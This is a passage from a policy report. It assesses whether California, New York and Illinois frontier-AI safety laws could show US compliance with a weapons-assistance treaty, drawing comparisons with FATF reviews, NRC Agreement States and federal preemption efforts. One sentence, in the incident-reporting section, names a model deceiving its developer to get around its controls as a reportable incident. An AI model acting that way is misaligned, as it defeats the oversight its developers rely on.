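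FATF's rating did not change. FATF had announced the upgrade in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024), where it scheduled the next American report for the country's next full evaluation. Its country page, *United States*, still listed the ratings "as of March 2024". The date was accurate, but anyone relying on the rating in early 2026 would have been relying on a duty that no longer applied to American companies. Checking the statute would not have helped much, because the Treasury had made the exemption by regulation and the Act had not been repealed.

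The next evaluation assessed the measures in force during a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). FATF adopted the report in October and published it on 1 December. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes its main findings on ownership. The evaluators rated the United States partially compliant on Recommendation 24 and again graded its effectiveness as low. They estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would still report, whereas the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies. They also found that state registries "generally do not collect" information on beneficial owners.

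| Date | Event | Rating on Recommendation 24 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | FATF adopts its evaluation | Non-compliant |
| January 2021 | Congress enacts the Corporate Transparency Act | Non-compliant |
| January 2024 | Companies begin reporting their owners | Non-compliant |
| March 2024 | FATF reassesses the rules | Largely compliant |
| March 2025 | The Treasury exempts domestic companies | Largely compliant |
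| August 2026 | The Treasury makes the exemption permanent | Largely compliant |
| October 2026 | FATF adopts a new evaluation, published on 1 December | Partially compliant |

The rating therefore lasted about nineteen months longer than the rule. It may have fallen partly because FATF tightened Recommendation 24 in 2022 and applied the stricter version in its new round of evaluations. But the evaluators also directly criticized the narrower reporting duty. They asked the United States to remove the exemption for Americans and gave it three years to act on their main recommendations. An OECD report in June had also found the country only partially compliant on ownership information, although Pinner (2026), in *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*, attributes that result to a poor definition in tax filings.

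The overall evaluation was fairly good, with high or substantial effectiveness in nine of eleven areas. In November, the Treasury announced the report's adoption under a headline that FATF had recognised the American system's effectiveness. A treaty partner who read only the headline would have missed the findings on ownership.

The evidence itself may soon disappear too. Domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports before the exemption, and Pycraft describes FinCEN's request to the National Archives for permission to dispose of them. The FATF evaluators noted the planned deletion in a footnote. A later administration that restored the duty might have to collect the information again.

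### Agreement States and the federal audit

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety, has a more orderly way of relying on states. Since 1959 the Atomic Energy Act has let it sign agreements that transfer its authority over many radioactive materials within a state to that state's government. These include materials that hospitals use to treat cancer and engineers use to inspect welds. Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962. Vermont became the 39th Agreement State in 2019 and Connecticut the 40th in 2025, and a few others have been preparing to join.

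Agreement States now issue well over four-fifths of American licences for radioactive materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still regulates nuclear reactors, imports and exports, and any quantity of uranium or plutonium large enough to sustain a chain reaction.

To obtain an agreement, a state's governor must certify that the state has an adequate programme for protecting public health and wants to take over the work. The NRC must then publish the proposed agreement for comment and find the programme adequate and compatible with its own. To be compatible, state rules must closely match federal ones on matters such as basic dose limits, but they may be stricter on many other subjects. States generally have three years to adopt their own version when the NRC changes a rule they must follow.

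The NRC checks the results through the Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program, or IMPEP. Every four or five years, a team of NRC staff and regulators from other Agreement States visits each state's programme. They read licence files, accompany inspectors, and examine how the state trains its staff, how it responds to accidents and complaints, and whether its legislation and regulations are up to date. The NRC reviews its own regional offices against the same main indicators, which makes it harder for a state to claim that it is held to a different standard.

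The team rates each indicator as satisfactory, satisfactory but needing improvement, or unsatisfactory. A board of senior NRC managers, with a non-voting state representative, then decides whether the programme overall is adequate to protect public health, adequate but in need of improvement, or not adequate. The board also decides whether it is compatible with the federal programme.

The NRC can respond to a weak state programme with more frequent checks, a formal improvement plan or probation, which it imposed on Georgia in 2013. It can also suspend or end an agreement if this is necessary to protect public health or the state has not met the statute's requirements. It must normally give notice and offer a hearing first, but in an emergency it can suspend an agreement at once. Idaho gave up its authority voluntarily in 1991, but no state appears to have lost its authority against its will,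 so the power matters mostly as a threat. The threat is credible because the NRC already licenses and inspects the same kinds of material elsewhere.

The United States reports under two nuclear safety treaties, and Agreement States matter much more to one than to the other. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers power plants, which the NRC regulates directly. The Joint Convention covers spent fuel and radioactive waste, including the commercial disposal of low-level waste, and all the operating sites for that disposal are in Agreement States. American reports under the Joint Convention present the states as part of a national system by explaining the federal statute, the transfer of authority and the IMPEP reviews. A foreign reader therefore has to trust an American agency's opinion of forty sets of state regulations instead of assessing them.

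### Why some of the evidence persuaded

The company ownership case is close to an experiment on how much state law counts on its own. State company law changed little between 2016 and 2026, while Congress added a national reporting duty and the Treasury then removed most of it. FATF's rating rose after the first change and fell after the second. It did not fall to its original level, perhaps because another federal rule has required banks since 2018 to identify the owners of many corporate customers.

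A national backstop probably helped most. The anti-corruption reviewers could tolerate uncertainty about state law because federal prosecutors could pursue so many of the same cases. The NRC can take over from a failing state regulator. When the Treasury exempted domestic companies, the companies themselves no longer had a comparable national duty, so the weaknesses in state registries mattered again.

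State laws that together cover the whole country can make up for the lack of a federal rule, as the bearer share bans show. Where coverage was incomplete, the reviewers looked at how much of the relevant activity was left uncovered and whether the duty was mandatory. They did not require a minimum number of states.

Reviewers can check more than the text of a law when data are collected centrally. FATF gave the United States credit for FinCEN's database, and the NRC keeps national records of accidents with radioactive material and of the most dangerous radioactive sources. The anti-corruption reviewers had impressive federal figures but apparently nothing similar from the states, so they could say little about how often state prosecutors used their laws.

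The weakest point in the international reviews was notice of changes in the law. FATF could properly assess the 2025 exemption only at the next evaluation. Agreement States, by contrast, send their proposed and final regulations to the NRC, which can object before an incompatible rule has been in force for years.

### Where frontier AI differs

Radioactive materials and shell companies are spread across the whole country, but a few companies in a few states account for most American frontier AI development, which makes the states' evidence stronger in one respect. If FATF could discount a gap in four minor centres of company formation, a treaty body could reasonably discount the absence of an AI law in Wyoming, as long as no major developer works there. The treaty body would do better to measure the share of frontier models that existing laws cover than to count the states that have passed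 one.

The same concentration makes the evidence fragile. If one of the forty Agreement States runs its programme badly, the other 39 programmes still work, and the NRC can step in. If California repealed its AI law or a court blocked it, much of the American evidence could suddenly disappear. A gap in coverage that looks negligible can also become serious as soon as one large developer moves into it.

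The NRC's system also began with a federal standard and a federal regulator, and states took over work that the NRC was already doing. States wrote their AI laws without a binding federal standard for frontier developers, and no federal agency audits how states enforce those laws. The United States could copy the IMPEP reviews without much difficulty, but a federal agency could take over enforcement from a state, as the NRC can, only if Congress first wrote federal rules to enforce.

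Even then, timing would be a problem. Two full FATF evaluations of the United States were ten years apart, and the NRC visits a state every four or five years. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a favourable finding about a state's AI law could be out of date before the reviewers published it.

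## What the California, New York and Illinois laws can prove

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws for the companies that train the largest AI models, but only California's is in force so far. The laws require these developers to plan for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, and to publish some information about their plans. None of the laws forbids developers from releasing a model that gives such help.

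### Three statutes with shared definitions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature then replaced its text with an amending act, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The New York and Illinois acts both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois gives developers another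 year before they need a safety framework or an auditor.

The table compares the enacted texts, as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
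| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Weapons risk | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same | Same |
| Cyber risk | A cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Same | Same |
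| Published safety framework | Large developers describe how they approach ten subjects | Large developers describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten | As in California |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
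| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| First official summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

A framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Every frontier developer must also publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

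A foreign reviewer would recognise most of what these laws require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and the commitments AI companies made at Seoul in 2024. It found the same four measures in all nine: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. If a treaty required these four measures, the state laws would be good evidence of compliance for the developers they cover.

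### No rule against releasing a dangerous model

A weapons-assistance ban would require more, because its main rule is a prohibition. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the legislature's first version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The 2026 amendment replaced that version with one that contains no such bar. California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement.

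New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what its models can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Large developers' duty to follow their own frameworks is more useful as evidence. If a company's framework promises not to release a model that could help an amateur grow a pathogen unless certain safeguards are in place, releasing such a model without those safeguards breaks state law, and the attorney general can sue. But the state is enforcing a prohibition that the company wrote and can change without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

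The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law because the act does not let the state decide which models are good or bad. The comparison fits all three acts. A company that sells shares in a risky business must be honest about the risk. Similarly, a frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This honesty is useful, but it would not satisfy a treaty that banned the dangerous activity itself.

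In June 2026 the federal Commerce Department effectively forced a frontier model off the market by barring Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes this as licensing in all but name, under legal authority that was never designed for AI. California could not have given a similar order under SB 53.

How much a framework proves also depends on how much the company puts in it. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's act by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. California's act requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, so a few vague sentences may be enough. New York's law includes the words "in detail", which give its officials a stronger case against a thin document, and those officials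 can also write rules. A treaty reviewer should therefore probably value New York's version most, once it is in force.

The three acts would therefore not be enough to show compliance with a treaty that required each party to make weapons assistance illegal. They would be stronger evidence under a looser duty, such as the duty to "prohibit and prevent" in Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention. A reviewer could count them towards prevention and look to federal criminal law for the prohibition.

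### What the definitions leave out

The acts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no minimum number of victims. This difference matters less for safety frameworks than for incident reports. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent poses a risk to far more than 50 people, whatever its users do, but an attack that hurt five people might never be reported to a state office.

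The wording on cyberattacks leaves a larger gap. The definition covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's network, the criminal is overseeing the model, so the definition does not cover the attack, even though a weapons-assistance ban would be meant to stop that kind of help.

The acts also exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". Treaty drafters would probably want a similar exception, because otherwise a model that repeated a chemistry textbook could put a country in breach. But a model can combine steps from thirty published papers into a working protocol, and it isn't clear whether the protocol is substantially similar to the papers.

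The three acts require little of smaller developers. A well-funded start-up can train a model above the 10^26 threshold long before it earns $500 million a year. It must then publish a basic report on the model and report incidents, but it does not need a framework, and the civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large developers. Models below the threshold are not covered. California's legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

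Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded. This exclusion makes sense in a state law, but a treaty would bind the federal government first. If an American weapons laboratory used a frontier model in its work, the United States would have to use federal evidence to account for it.

### Developers in other states

New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to others to use, modify or copy, so a Texas company with customers in Manhattan is covered. The act's wording also covers a foreign company that publishes a model for anyone to download, though collecting a penalty from it could be difficult. Illinois uses the same test for its disclosure statement. Neither Illinois's law nor California's has a general clause on where it applies, and a court would probably look for some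 connection to the state.

For models on general sale, these laws therefore reach well beyond the three states. They are weakest for a model that a company in another state trains and uses only internally. New York's act wouldn't apply to it, and California's might not either. Internal use can be dangerous, so all three legislatures require large developers to send a state office a summary of their assessments of its risks, by default every three months. If the treaty covered the whole United States, there would be a gap in the evidence if a developer in Texas used its best model only internally.

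The offices in New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. From 2027, anybody will be able to check coverage by comparing those lists with the companies known to be training frontier models. This would give a treaty body a measure of coverage like the one FATF used for company directors.

### Where an incident report goes

A developer in San Francisco that sells its model nationwide could learn on 1 March 2027 that the model helped an attacker release a toxic chemical, injuring 60 people. The company would have to report by 4 March to the new office in New York, and to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. It would have until 16 March to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, although California is its home state.

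The first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a plain statement of what happened. If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the FBI or the local police, within 24 hours. This alert is the only mandatory step through which a federal official might learn of the incident.

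State officials must then review the report. In California and Illinois they "may transmit" it to the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. New York's office may send it to "other governmental entities". No provision requires officials to tell the federal government, and none mentions a treaty body. The attack would appear in an American treaty report as a result of these laws only if a state official decided to pass it on and the State Department decided to use it.

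The public would learn little in the meantime. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Their annual summaries contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and the acts don't require officials to count weapons cases separately. California and New York could include the March attack in summaries published in early 2028, and Illinois could do so by January 2029. Readers might learn that one incident had occurred, but not that it involved a chemical weapon.

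Developers would not have to report many of the events that a treaty body would most want to know about. A critical safety incident requires actual harm, except when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model gave a user a working recipe for a nerve agent and the police arrested the user before anyone was hurt, the developer would ordinarily have nothing to report, even though a weapons-assistance ban would prohibit giving that recipe. A draft federal bill would not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it leaves out the deception cases.

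Employees may be a better source of evidence than the reports. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell a federal authority that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Staff can do this before anyone is injured and without waiting for a state official to forward information. New York's act has no such protection.

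Much of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model failed a test on pathogens could help an attacker, and all three acts let developers redact published documents to protect public safety, national security and trade secrets. Developers must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. So the evidence often exists, but these acts give the federal government no right to demand it for a treaty report.

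### When a federal standard can replace the state's

Under California's act, developers could end up reporting incidents directly to the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then comply with California's reporting rules by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and doing so, but failing to meet that standard after the declaration violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

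Guidance documents are not normally binding, but under this arrangement a developer that had opted into one could face a state penalty for ignoring it. The federal government could therefore write a reporting standard, receive the reports itself and rely on California to punish violations, without an act of Congress. This would be much better for a treaty reviewer than the present system, because the national government would hold the information it was reporting on.

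In California and New York, the equivalence rule covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to meet the state's framework requirements. New York also requires a copy of each federal report. California does not, so its office could have less information after a designation than before. Illinois lets a federal standard replace its whole act, but only if the standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

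Current federal programmes don't seem to qualify, because they involve testing models in advance, while the state provisions call for standards on reporting incidents afterwards. The executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

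### Eleven months of possible enforcement

In early December 2026, any record of enforcement can come only from California and cover only eleven months. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. A lawsuit would be public, but an incident report or a quiet warning to a company would not. California doesn't have to publish its first figures until January 2027. Its Department of Technology must also recommend then whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

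A small number of lawsuits could mean that developers were obeying the law, or that the law required so little that they could hardly break it. Bullock's view that xAI's thin framework is lawful suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. One violation in California costs a large developer at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, and a much smaller share if it earns well over $500 million.

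New York's Department of Financial Services has the widest power to make the law stricter. Its new office may adopt rules "as needed", and may consider requiring more information after an incident or having frameworks sent to it directly. The act doesn't require the office to write any rules or set a deadline for them. California's emergency office can make rules to designate federal standards, while the Illinois act gives no explicit rulemaking power, as Bullock points out. A treaty report that cites New York's law should include any rules the office has adopted by then, because they could change what the law proves.

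### Can states do this work?

Bullock, a specialist in AI law who wants a stronger federal system, doubts that states can do this. The federal government has far more money, expertise and experience in writing complex rules, and Bullock thinks it is the only body the country could realistically trust with the most sensitive national security work. New York's financial regulator may also face practical and constitutional limits when supervising software companies in California.

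The Illinois audits are Bullock's main example. The act bars financial ties between auditor and developer, as well as payment that depends on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the act sets few requirements for competence beyond "demonstrated competence" and experience with technical experts. Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), by the Center for American Entrepreneurship, an advocacy group for start-ups, goes further and argues that nobody yet has the infrastructure for credible audits.

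The audits also cover less than a foreign reader might assume. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and examines its internal controls. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the safeguards would stop someone from getting help with a weapon, so a developer that perfectly followed a weak framework could get a clean report.

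Others see the states as a working model for the country. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California requires transparency, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also presents all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI has endorsed the approach as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. When signing the Illinois act, Governor JB Pritzker similarly said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald.

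CSIS argues that states are useful for testing legislation, because their strict bills failed and their moderate ones became law, which shows Congress what is workable. Bullock partly agrees, noting that the draft federal bill copies some of California's transparency provisions almost word for word.

The supporters are right that states can write a coherent common standard, and the shared definitions would let the State Department describe the three statutes as one set of duties. But Bullock doubts that a state office can judge the quality of a developer's tests for biological risk, and a common standard doesn't show that it can. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the laws, so money may not be the main obstacle. Expertise is harder to get, especially on nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

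States can handle technical regulation with federal support, as the Agreement States do under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews, but no federal agency gives the new state AI offices comparable support. The nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but none of the three acts gives a state office the right to see CAISI's test results.

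## How federal preemption could change the evidence

As of early December 2026, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are still on the books. But President Trump has tried for a year to eliminate state AI laws, and members of Congress have written several bills that would override at least some of them. If one of these efforts succeeds, the United States could lose most of the binding rules for developers that it might cite in a treaty report. But it could have better evidence than it has now if stronger federal rules replace the state laws.

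### The ways a state law can fall

The law firm Baker Botts gives two examples of express preemption by Congress. The Airline Deregulation Act stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and the Clean Air Act largely stops them from limiting emissions from new vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver.

Courts can find that a federal law implicitly preempts state law even if it has no preemption clause. Implied preemption is a fairly weak threat to state frontier AI laws for now, because Congress has not set rules for frontier developers that those laws could contradict. A federal agency's regulations can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

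A court can also strike down a state law under the Constitution itself. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over interstate trade, and the Supreme Court has long read it as a limit on states even when Congress has not legislated. A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. The frontier laws treat a developer in Austin like one in San Francisco, so a challenger would have to argue that they in effect govern AI development across the country. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. Still, the frontier laws are good evidence because they reach developers in other states, and that reach also exposes them to this kind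 of challenge.

The First Amendment may be the more serious risk, because the three laws work mainly by making companies publish information. Courts generally let a state require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. A frontier developer could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is also opinion. California would reply that a safety framework describes the company's own tests and safeguards, which seems the better argument. If the developer won, a court might strike down the duty to publish but leave the confidential incident reports in place, and a treaty partner would lose the only part of the evidence it could read for itself.

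### Foreign affairs as a limit on states

Courts can also strike down a state law because it interferes with the national government's foreign policy. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions and let the President adjust them. The European Union and Japan complained at the World Trade Organization that the Massachusetts law put the United States in breach of an agreement on government purchasing. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law. Massachusetts had the same goal as Congress, but its rigid rule took away bargaining power that Congress had given the President.

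*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the frontier laws because it concerned a duty to disclose. California required insurers to disclose details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could find unpaid claims. President Clinton had made an agreement with Germany under which a German foundation would pay such claims. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that California's law interfered with the President's policy of encouraging voluntary settlements.

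The Trump administration has already made claims that could support a similar argument about AI. In a framework of March 2026, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Such implications alone would probably not be enough to preempt a state law. In both *Crosby* and *Garamendi*, the Supreme Court found that the state law obstructed a definite federal policy, set out in a statute or in international agreements. In *Medellín*, the Court also read *Garamendi* narrowly, as a case about the long practice of settling private claims by executive agreement.

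A federal trial judge in Sacramento rejected a broader version of the argument in *United States v. California* (2020). California and Quebec had linked their emissions trading schemes, so that companies in one place could use permits issued in the other. The Justice Department sued in 2019, claiming that the link was an unconstitutional treaty or compact and that it undercut the President's foreign policy. The judge ruled for California on the treaty and compact claims in March 2020 and on the foreign policy claim in July. The government had pointed to Trump's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, but the judge did not see this as a clear policy that conflicted with California's programme. The Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but it suggests that a president needs more than a general interest in a subject to override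 state law on foreign policy grounds.

Joining a treaty with a weapons-assistance ban could make the state laws easier to challenge in court. The treaty would give the federal government the definite policy it now lacks, and *Crosby* shows that a state law can be preempted even when it shares the federal goal. The Justice Department might argue that New York's reporting rules interfered with a system the President had negotiated. If the federal government wanted to keep the state laws as evidence of compliance, it could avoid most of this risk by telling courts that the laws help carry out the treaty. The Senate could also say so when it approved the treaty, or Congress could say so in a statute.

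### The executive's campaign

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects to "50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a minimally burdensome national standard. It did not displace any state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state requirements remain in force until a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them. An executive order directs federal officials, who must then find a legal basis for carrying it out.

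The Attorney General had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. After that, the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules. Trump also asked advisers to draft legislation and told them to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but he did not name laws on catastrophic risk as an exception.

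The funding provisions could cause a treaty reviewer the most difficulty. States with "onerous" laws would lose some federal broadband funding. Agencies also had to consider offering other grants only to states that signed a binding agreement not to enforce their AI laws during the grant period. If California signed one, SB 53 would remain law, and a foreign official who read the statute would not know that the state had agreed not to enforce it.

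The Justice Department announced the Task Force on 9 January 2026, with the Attorney General as chair. Baker Botts expected it to move slowly, since Commerce would have to refer a law, the Justice Department sue, and a judge grant an injunction. Still, six months after the order, states were increasingly passing the kind of laws it targeted, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

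On 20 March the White House published its AI framework for Congress. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a set of nonbinding recommendations. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws against fraud and child abuse, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models. A state could hardly enforce a weapons-assistance ban under that last restriction, because such a ban is meant to prevent unlawful conduct by other people. The White House also advised against creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI. If Congress followed all these recommendations, it isn't clear who would write the rules for developers that a treaty required.

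On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement based on a different theory, that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The commission's theory grew out of Trump's complaint about states that make models alter truthful answers, so the frontier laws are not an obvious target. A future state law that required models to withhold accurate instructions for making a nerve agent might be a likelier target, although refusing to answer is different from deceiving someone.

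### A Colorado law suspended without a ruling

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems in areas such as hiring and mortgage lending. xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026 under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and other parts of the Constitution. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.

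The case has not ended, and no judge has ruled on any of these arguments. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that all sides agreed to a pause, which a magistrate judge approved on 27 April. The pause ends 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final implementing rules. Colorado's Attorney General may not open an investigation into any violation that occurs before the pause ends. The pause also covers any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session.

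Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement law on 14 May, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The Attorney General's rules were still only proposals in late October, when business groups asked for changes and more time (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The new law could therefore take effect while the official responsible for enforcing it is barred from doing so. A reviewer could learn this from the court's docket but not from the statute.

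xAI has done less well in Minnesota, where it challenged a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. It filed its case on 27 July 2026, days before the ban took effect on 1 August. In September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. So a lawsuit does not necessarily stop a state law, and a state's decision to agree to a pause can matter as much as the strength of the challenge. A company that first sued over New York's or Illinois's frontier act in late December might face the same objection about delay.

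Neither case involves a frontier law. Broadband Breakfast reviewed a year of federal preemption efforts on 29 November and mentioned no suit against the California, New York or Illinois acts. The Justice Department joined the Colorado case under a civil rights statute that lets it intervene in important equal protection disputes. The frontier laws are not about discrimination, so the department could not join a suit against them in the same way. It would probably have to bring its own case, as it did over California's link with Quebec.

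### Congress moves from a moratorium towards a floor

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed later that year. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the next serious proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal rules in exchange for preemption.

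The draft would have required safety frameworks, incident reports and twice-yearly audits from large developers. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. A document from Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), concluded that all three laws could be preempted.

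Nobody knows exactly what else the draft would have preempted, because no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating". Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, however its drafters describe it. The Supreme Court took that approach in 2012 to another California pork law, treating its ban on selling certain meat as an order to slaughterhouses. On this reading, the draft would also have preempted parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock was more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks will probably be greater.

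The sponsors narrowed the bill's bar on state laws before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Under Section 9(b), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this answered the main objection of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft and now supports the bill (*Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*). But these are the three areas that the frontier laws cover. A state could argue that "new" spares existing laws, but the sponsors say they want a uniform national standard, which suggests otherwise (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

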